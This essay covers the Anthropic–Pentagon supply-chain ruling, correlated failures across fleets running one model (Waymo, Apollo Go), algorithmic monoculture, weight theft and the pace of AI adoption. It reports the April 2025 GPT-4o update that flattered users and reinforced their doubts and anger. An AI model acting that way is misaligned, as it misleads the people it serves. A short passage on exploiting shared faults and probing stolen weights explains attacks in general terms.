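In 2026 American courts took up the question of who can change a military's software. Anthropic let the Pentagon use its Claude models, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. In March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

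One of the Pentagon's reasons for blacklisting Anthropic was that the company could alter its model's weights and guardrails. Another was that an Anthropic executive had asked questions after a contractor used Claude in a sensitive operation overseas. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the questions raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic replied that it could not control its models once they were running in classified settings, as Axios reports in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

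Both sides had a point. The model weights on the Pentagon's own computers don't change unless someone replaces them, so Anthropic can't switch the model off remotely. But Anthropic decides how to train the next version. A customer can keep the old model, which stays under its control but gradually becomes outdated, or install the new one and accept whatever the developer has changed.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case, asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. On September 25 it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority pointed out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the department can't use systems "trapped in amber". The law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so as to deny its function, and the majority read it as not requiring a bad motive.

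Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulation", which the law lists alongside acts such as sabotage, covers deliberate deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the opposing argument that a military can't plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

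The majority's reasoning about updates could apply to almost any supplier of trained software. Anduril or Shield AI will also decide how to train the next version of a pilot program, even if they never object to how the Air Force uses it. Anthropic differed by refusing to accept the Pentagon's terms, and Henderson's objection is strongest on that point.

A federal judge in California had reached a different result on August 27 about a separate designation under a narrower law. Judge Rita Lin found that designation unlawful and noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The appeals court said it did not dispute her decision but was applying a broader law.

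On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, because since 2018 the court had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch. The designation remains in force unless a court changes the September ruling.

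A military can reduce its dependence on a supplier without going to court. It can test each update before installing it, keep earlier versions ready, and pay a second company to maintain a working alternative. The Air Force's standard connection for uncrewed jets makes that last option easier. Training its own models would give a military the most control, and no outside company could refuse a change to the software, but the military would have to pay the fixed cost of training itself.

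## What happens when every copy has the same fault?

Copying a model reproduces its mistakes as exactly as its skills. If a model misreads one kind of road sign, every car that runs it will misread that sign. Human drivers also make many mistakes, but mostly different ones at different times. An operator whose machines all run the same model has to plan for many of them failing at once, which can limit how fast it can safely expand.

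### Ordinary days and the worst day

Suppose an operator has 10,000 machines, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the faults are independent, such as a worn cable in one machine and a dirty lens in another, about ten machines fail on a typical day. If the machines instead share one fault, and the condition that triggers it occurs everywhere on one day in 1,000, all 10,000 fail on that day and none fail on the other days.

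| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Failures on most days | 4 to 16 | 0 |
| Likely worst day in three years | About 22 | 10,000 |
| Chance within a year of a day when all fail | Practically zero | 31 percent |

A crew that can recover 20 machines a day would cope well with the independent faults. It would need 500 days to recover from the shared fault, unless the machines could restart by themselves.

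Real fleets fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between any two machines' failures, n is the number of machines and p is each one's chance of failing, the variance of the daily total is:

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is the typical distance from the average. For these 10,000 machines it is about 3 if ρ is 0 and 316 if ρ is 1. It reaches 32 when ρ is only 0.01, a correlation too small to notice in a trial with 20 machines.

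A larger fleet also adds less evidence of safety than its mileage suggests. Ten thousand cars can test ordinary junctions 10,000 times as fast as one car, but they don't encounter big city-wide power cuts any more often. However many cars it had, the operator would need about 3,000 days without a mass failure to show by experience alone that city-wide events cause such failures less than once in 1,000 days. Cars in other cities provide separate evidence, and a developer can simulate the events it thinks of.

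### Fleets that failed together

The table shows five cases from 2025 and 2026.

| What went wrong | What it affected | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| A GPT-4o update flattered users, April 2025 | ChatGPT, with 500 million weekly users | 5 days from release to full withdrawal |
| Cars drove past stopped school buses, autumn 2025 | 3,067 Waymo cars | 2 months from wide release to complete fix |
| Cars stalled in a power cut, December 2025 | Waymo's San Francisco fleet | Service back the next day |
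| Cars stopped on main roads, March 2026 | At least 100 Apollo Go cars in Wuhan | 4 months until partial service |
| Cars entered freeway construction zones, from April 2026 | 3,871 Waymo cars | 10 weeks, then a second halt in November |

A software update dated August 20, 2025 introduced the school-bus fault. Waymo's cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and some cars then treated a stopped school bus as a vehicle they were blocking and drove on. Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

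The power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and they sent so many requests at once that some waited in the road for an answer. Mobile phone networks also failed, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports. Residents complained of blocked junctions for six hours, and Waymo suspended service that evening, according to Fintool, a financial research site.

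The cars all followed the same confirmation rule and sent their requests to the same queue. Suppose remote staff can answer 300 requests an hour, which is ample on a normal day, and 1,000 cars ask for help within a few minutes. The last car will wait more than three hours. An operator that plans its staff around average demand, as in the earlier estimate of 70 shifts a day for 20,000 cars, will have far too few people on such a day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule when its fleet was small. In response to the power cut, it sent every car information about outages so that the cars would ask less often.

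The stoppage in Wuhan did more damage. It began at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, in a city where Baidu had more than 1,000 robotaxis, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, and police blamed a "system failure", according to The Express Tribune (2026). 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a safety rule that made the cars stop where they were. Some were on elevated roads, where one passenger waited almost two hours for rescue. Baidu hadn't published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

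After the outage, China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits, so companies across the industry could not add cars, start pilot programs or enter new cities (Alvarez 2026, *China suspends robotaxi permits after Baidu Apollo Go outage in Wuhan*). S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that share prices also fell at other Chinese robotaxi companies. The authorities allowed permits again in July (San Vicente 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*), and Apollo Go's cars returned to Wuhan's outer districts in August.

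Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones is the best documented of the 2026 cases, and it shows that a repair can reach every car and still fail. Six cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April, five of them on the same day. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given priority to avoiding another hazard. Public freeway rides returned in late July, after the June update described earlier, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

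Then, on November 5, three Waymo cars drove into another closure near Burlingame, California. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways from November 11, and the company paused freeway rides everywhere (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Its cars had been able to use freeways in five of 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The new incidents may have had a different cause from those in May, but two events in one region stopped freeway service in all five areas.

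OpenAI could repair a fault in ChatGPT much faster, and no vehicles were involved. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the new version flattered people and could reinforce their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million.

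### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field contains the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a disaster.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or buy a more accurate ranking from a supplier that sells both firms the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

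Suppose two firms are hiring, and one candidate is outstanding while the many others are ordinary. Each firm's recruiters rank her first half the time, and the algorithm does so 70 percent of the time. When either method misses her, she could be anywhere on the list. If both firms use their own recruiters, the chance that one of them hires her is 1 − 0.5², or 75 percent. If both use the algorithm, the chance is only about 70 percent, because the second firm takes the next name on the same list, and if she wasn't first, she is unlikely to be second.

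Each firm would still choose the algorithm. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm has about a 35 percent chance of hiring her by using it too, and a 32.5 percent chance by using recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under two general conditions there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms prefer the shared algorithm but together hire worse people than before.

Raghavan has since argued that the danger is smaller than critics think. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that people make correlated mistakes too, such as overrating attractive candidates. They also reject the popular claim that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work, because if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whichever algorithms firms use.

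Their other main reply is that one shared system could combine many algorithms. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared ranking that averaged all the firms' estimates did best, separate rankings did almost as well, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. They admit that building such a combined system may be impractical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

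These replies concern the average quality of decisions. That was not the problem in the example of the 10,000 machines, so the replies are much less reassuring about stalled cars.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using several models protects a fleet only if they fail on different occasions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models and found that their errors were correlated. In one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

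Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently, 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none.

Adding more models helps surprisingly little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. The factor from the variance formula above gives the number of independent judges that they were worth:

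9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions about Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often went to a common wrong answer.

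It may be better to improve each model than to look for different ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, break down the chance that two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose each model's error rate, p, is 20 percent. In one test, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, which by this formula would cut shared errors from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Halving each model's error rate instead would cut them to 4.2 percent. Mixing families helped even less in the measured results, where shared errors fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one method and rose slightly with another.

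All these studies used written questions. Two driving systems with different sensors, maps and training data might have less in common than two language models trained on much of the same internet text.

### One repair for every copy

An advantage of shared faults is that an update can correct them in every machine, just as it can add a new skill. Waymo's correction for passing stopped school buses reached every car. If 10,000 human drivers had the same habit and a course cured 90 percent of them, a thousand would still do it, and new drivers would arrive with the same habit.

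A single algorithm is also easier to inspect. Hedden and Raghavan argue that investigators can find discrimination more easily when one ranking determines who gets hired than when dozens interact. Waymo's engineers could trace the school-bus fault to one release, whereas 10,000 drivers' bad habits would have many separate causes, some of them unknown.

A fleet whose cars share a fault can still be safer on average than human drivers. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If that is right, replacing the cars with human drivers until every shared fault was gone would probably have injured more people. But an average like this is of little use for judging the risk in an earthquake,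 when hundreds of stopped cars could block fire engines.

### What precautions cost in time

The usual precaution is a staged rollout, in which the operator installs a new version on a few machines, watches them, and extends it to the rest only if no fault appears. Suppose an operator with 10,000 machines runs the new version on 100 of them for a week, then on 1,000 for another week. If the new version gives each machine an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each day, the operator has a 50 percent chance of seeing a failure in the first week and is almost certain to see one in the second.

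Two weeks, however, are very unlikely to reveal a fault that appears only under a condition that occurs one day in 1,000, because that condition has a 1.4 percent chance of coming up in 14 days. To find such a fault, the developer has to create the condition on purpose, for example by switching off the traffic lights in a simulator or cutting a test car's connection.

A staged rollout can also fail because the operator measures the wrong thing. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update on a small group of users, who liked it, as people tend to like flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the favorable figures. It has since said that it will treat such behavior as a reason to block a release and will sometimes add a trial with volunteers. Waymo took about four weeks to extend its August 2025 release to most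 of its fleet, but the first known school-bus incident came about a week later, on September 22.

Staging also slows good updates. The last citation for passing a school bus dates from November 14, nine days after Waymo began sending out the correction. An operator can send out urgent repairs faster, but then it has less time to find out whether they cause new faults.

Testing a new version on a few machines first delays expansion only slightly, because other new machines can go to work with the old version in the meantime. Even if expansion stopped completely for two weeks, a fleet that doubles every year would miss less than 3 percent growth. If it stopped for four months, as long as Apollo Go was absent from Wuhan, the fleet would miss 26 percent. A careful operator may therefore grow faster in the long run than a hasty one.

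Regulators could also require more evidence as a fleet grows. The safety researchers Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman want operators to need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle large-scale failures, according to a Reuters article quoted in funkyweird's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). Operators would have to wait for approval at each threshold, but only once for the whole fleet.

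If an operator ran two different models with unrelated faults, each on 5,000 machines, mass failures would happen twice as often but would usually stop only half the fleet. Both halves would fail on the same day about once in a million days. But the operator would have to train, test and update both models. At $1 billion per model, as in the earlier invented example, the second would add $100,000 to the cost of each machine in a fleet of 10,000, but only $1,000 in a fleet of a million. Developing the second model could take years, though the first could work in the meantime.

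A second model wouldn't help if both depended on the same network or the same remote staff. A car that can get itself off the road without help is better protection against the failures in Wuhan and San Francisco. According to 凤凰网科技, a draft Chinese standard from June requires a driverless car's own software to handle a lost connection instead of leaving it to remote staff. Keeping the previous version ready is even cheaper, and it let OpenAI undo its mistake in a day, but it can't help with a fault that the old version also has.

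### One weakness, one theft

Attackers can also trigger a shared fault deliberately. Someone who discovers that a certain sticker makes one car run a stop sign can use it against every car with the same software, whereas human drivers have to be bribed or tricked one at a time. An attacker who could send out false updates would control the whole fleet without needing to find a weakness in the model.

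Stealing the weights makes weaknesses easier to find. With the file on their own computers, thieves can try millions of inputs without anyone noticing, then use only the ones that work. In a war, an army that copied the enemy's pilot software could practice against it as often as it liked. Thieves also get the system's skills without paying for the training. Karnofsky's worry about copies that act together would then extend to stolen copies working for the thieves.

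Large models are somewhat easier to guard, since they can stay in a few data centers with limited outgoing connections. Copying a 1 TB model at 10 megabits per second would take more than nine days, long enough for a security team to notice. A 7 GB model would take about an hour and a half. Small models also tend to run on board, so every machine holds a copy, and a thief needs only one. Encryption and tamper-resistant chips make the file harder to extract, but an enemy who captures a drone has months to try.

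An owner who discovers a theft can change passwords and replace keys but can't get the file back. Training a new model would remove some of the weaknesses the thieves had found, but the owner would have to pay the fixed cost again, and the thieves would still have the old model's skills.

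## Could adoption stay slow even if copying is fast?

Customers may use a model for very little even if its developer has made it capable, has enough chips and can safely update every copy. Adoption lag is the time between when a technology first works and when it is widely used. It lasted decades for some past technologies, and researchers disagree about whether it will last that long for AI.

### The case for slow adoption

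The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a long lag in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. Researchers first invent a method, and companies turn it into products. People then have to start using the products, and organizations and laws have to change before society gets the full benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "adoption is about software use, not availability". Copying can make a product available to everyone at once without changing their habits.

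They expect the longest delays where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work, they had listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that tests don't catch. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in tests came partly from diagnoses doctors had already made.

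This argument doesn't assume that AI progress will slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their AI as Normal Technology newsletter that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect models to improve quickly while people and organizations set the pace of change. But they think today's institutions can change, and they have founded a research group to study how to reform them.

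### How factories adopted electricity

The standard example of slow adoption, from the economic historian Paul David, is electricity. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had power stations by the early 1880s. Yet around 1900 only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!). *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) puts electricity's share of factory power at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

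In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners built these factories on several floors around the engine, according to History News Network. At first, many owners kept this layout and added electric motors, each turning a section of shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then put the whole factory on one floor, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and change one department without stopping the others. American manufacturing output, relative to the labor and capital it used, grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1 percent a year.

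Owners also had a financial reason to wait. Their old plants still worked, and replacing a working plant saves money only if the full cost of production in a new one, including the building, is lower than the running cost of the old one. Suppose an old plant costs $60 per unit in labor and $40 in other running costs, or $100 in total. A new one would cost $40 in labor, $35 in other running costs and $30 for the building and machines, or $105 in total, so the owner keeps the old plant. If wages rise by half, the old plant costs $130 per unit and the new one $125, so the owner rebuilds.

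Something similar seems to have happened in the United States. David and Wright report that industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, largely because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Electricity had also become much cheaper. This weakens the example as evidence for slow adoption, because it suggests that the lag depends partly on how much money a firm can save. Firms could reorganize much sooner for an AI system that saved them a great deal.

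New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of use grow by a steady percentage each year. If a share p of factory power is electric, the odds are:

p ÷ (1 − p)

Electric motors took about 19 years to go from 5 percent adoption (odds of 1 to 19) to 50 percent (odds of 1 to 1), so the odds doubled roughly every four and a half years. In the 1920s, they doubled about every five years.

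### The case for fast adoption

Binder expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled laborers than like cars or trains. Cars needed paved roads and filling stations, while a new accountant needs a desk, access to the files and someone to answer questions. An AI system that could learn the job as a person does would fit into the same position without the firm having to reorganize first.

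Employers in the United States hire around 5 million people in a typical month. At that rate, they could take on 140 million AI workers in a little over two years. That number is the low end of the capacity Epoch AI expects from chips shipped through 2027. But most new employees replace someone who has left, so the manager already knows what they will do. Finding work for 140 million additional workers would be much harder.

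Binder also argues that the lag matters little. Nobody knows whether AI that can do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and he calls a few years of delay "a rounding error" compared with that uncertainty. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen. But if output doubles every year, a country that starts three years late will have an eighth of the output of an otherwise identical rival, so the lag could decide which country is most powerful.

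His evidence that adoption is speeding up is that people took to generative AI faster than to the personal computer or the internet. Surveys by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) support this for overall use. By late 2024, 45 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI, and its use had grown faster than that of either earlier technology after its first mass-market product. At work, though, generative AI had spread only as fast as the personal computer.

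Even the general comparison may make AI adoption look faster than it is. A personal computer was expensive, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also points out that counting users ignores how much they use it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it helped with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

ChatGPT's early growth is also weaker evidence of fast adoption than it looks. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that it reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *AI as Normal Technology* that Instagram was of little use until people's friends joined and that Netflix required a subscription. They add that ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million. But it had 500 million weekly users by April 2025, so it seems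 to have kept doubling roughly once a year, which is fast for a product that size.

### Trying a tool and replacing a process

Surveys in 2026 found that trying AI tools was much more common than replacing whole processes with AI. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a letter is trying a tool. The letter still goes to the same manager for approval, and the firm needs the same staff. When a firm replaces a process, software reads the incoming request, decides what to do and replies, while people handle only the exceptions.

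The figures below come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces Census Bureau data.

| Measure in the United States, 2026 | Share |
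|---|---|
| People who use generative AI at all (May) | 62% |
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week (spring) | 39.2% |
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks (September–October) | 24.6% |
| Workers who say AI now does a task once given to another person (July) | 20% |
| Work hours in which people use generative AI (spring) | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved (spring) | 2.2% |

Epoch AI's survey comes closest to measuring how often AI replaces human work. Epoch asked 1,106 employed adults whether AI now did all or nearly all of any of ten common tasks that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. One in five said yes for at least one task, most often data analysis (7.1 percent of respondents). Workers reported saving time in 53 percent of cases where AI did most or all of a task, and in 37 percent where it did only part. About one in six tasks done with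 AI took longer than before. Epoch cautions that handing a task to AI doesn't necessarily mean somebody lost a job.

The time savings are modest. If everyone works 40 hours a week, saving 2.2 percent of all work hours means saving about 2.2 hours a week for each person who uses AI at work. This estimate roughly fits the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), in which about a third of users said AI had cut one to two hours from their tasks.

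The share of work hours in which people use generative AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in about seven quarters. The odds, meaning the ratio of hours with AI to hours without it, were doubling every 2.7 years, about 1.7 times as fast as they did for electric motors. If that rate continued, people would be using AI in half of all work hours in about ten years. Two measurements are a weak basis for such a projection, and using AI for an hour's work is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory.

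According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), the Census Bureau found that 3.7 percent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 10 percent did in late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, which immediately raised the figure to about 18 percent, so figures from before and after the change are not comparable. Large firms are much more likely to use AI. In October 2026, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

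*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 69 percent, from nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. But the executives themselves used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. In the Census data, 95.7 percent of firms reported no effect on employment, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and cuts.

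Executives expect somewhat larger effects over the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4 percent and jobs falling 0.7 percent. There are also early signs of an effect on whole industries. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that productivity grew faster in European and American industries that used more AI, though they don't claim that AI caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge substantial job losses in a few occupations, including translation and copywriting. In those jobs, AI could do most of the work from text alone, and customers could switch without reorganizing anything.

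### What causes the delay

Redesigning work is the closest parallel to rebuilding the factories. In interviews for the OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence*, organizations that help firms adopt AI reported that managers often can't see how it would help with real problems and underestimate how much of the firm would have to change. Suppose an insurer takes ten days to settle a claim, and only two hours of that is reading and writing. If AI cuts the two hours to ten minutes, the customer still waits nearly ten days unless the insurer also removes some of the approvals. A more capable AI could study the process, propose a better one and test it alongside the old one, but managers would still have to agree to give up their approvals. New firms have no old process to dismantle, so they may be the first to get the full benefit.

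Of the delays in adopting AI, better models could probably do the most to shorten the work of connecting it to existing systems. Much of this work is programming, such as moving records out of old databases, and AI is already good at programming. OpenAI now sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models, and future models could presumably do much of that work themselves. But some old systems remain in use for reasons other than the difficulty of programming. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of delay are obvious, because replacing it requires agreement and money from many parties, which better software can't provide.

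In 2024, about 12 percent of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that doctors have good reason to be careful, because they can face malpractice claims and have to follow professional codes. Liability depends on both the technology and the law. More accurate models would cause fewer injuries, so they should be cheaper to insure. Insurers could also learn faster from identical copies than from individual doctors, because every hospital's results would add to one record. But a shared fault could produce thousands of claims at once, which insurers dislike. And however good the model is, a court or legislature has to decide whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer pays when it is wrong.

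Licensing is mostly a human decision. Some laws ban AI from giving legal advice, and passing the bar exam doesn't exempt a model from them. Drug approval is only partly a human decision. AI could design better trials and perhaps replace some with simulations, but regulators would have to accept the results, and some side effects take years to appear in patients. Binder expects competition to overcome such barriers. If one US state bans the robots, he argues, factories will open in another state, which will collect the profits. His argument is persuasive for goods that can be shipped across borders, but less so for nursing or court work, which people need where they live.

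Public and labor opposition could grow as AI improves, because better models threaten more jobs. Kapoor and colleagues cite the resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. Unions can also delay automation by contract. In 2025, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts agreed to a contract that keeps a ban on fully automated terminals until 2030. Lower prices and a good safety record may win over customers, but they give dockworkers little reason to accept automation.

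Financing is probably the smallest obstacle for office software, since customers can pay as they use it. Robots and new factories need much more money up front. Binder expects capital to "flood in" once AI can do the work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that spending on data centers, hardware and networks had already doubled to 1.4 percent of US GDP by early 2026. For a firm deciding whether to reorganize, the larger problem is not knowing whether the investment will pay off, which organizations the OECD interviewed called a significant barrier. More capable AI would make the return larger and easier to predict, but a recession could still halt investment for a year or two.

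### What each side expects to see

The two camps disagree less about the next few years than their reputations suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superhuman. They agree that AI will spread gradually until there is "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people do at least as well, and faster and more cheaply. None of them thought it would most likely arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* authors' median estimates for its arrival were 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor think people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

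The main dispute is about what happens afterward. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself and become capable enough to overcome the supposed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. They say they are more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself, and agree that strong AGI in wide use within a decade would mean their view had failed.

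Slow adoption in 2027 or 2028 would therefore be weak evidence for either side, because both predict it. A better test is how long firms take to adopt AI once it can reliably do a whole job. Neither side has published forecasts for these measures, so the expectations in this table are drawn from their arguments.

| Measure | 2026 | If organizations set the pace | If capable AI spreads like skilled labor |
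|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours in which people use AI | 6.3% | About 13% by mid-2029, with no jump when better models appear | A sharp rise within a year or two of AI mastering whole jobs, then a fall as AI works alone |
| Firms where AI has changed staffing | About 4% | A few points more each year | Most office-based firms within a few years |
| Firms that gain most | Little effect so far | Established firms that slowly redesign their work | New firms with very few employees |
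| Licensed work | A person remains responsible | The same well into the 2030s | Some places let AI practice alone, and others soon follow |

Accounting would be a good test case, because most of the work is digital but firms still have to trust the result. If AI could do an accountant's whole job by 2030 and firms still employed just as many accountants in 2035, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about the lag. If firms had instead replaced most of their accountants by 2032, Binder's comparison with skilled labor would look much more plausible. If AI still couldn't do the job in 2030, we couldn't tell from the number of accountants how quickly firms adopt AI that can.
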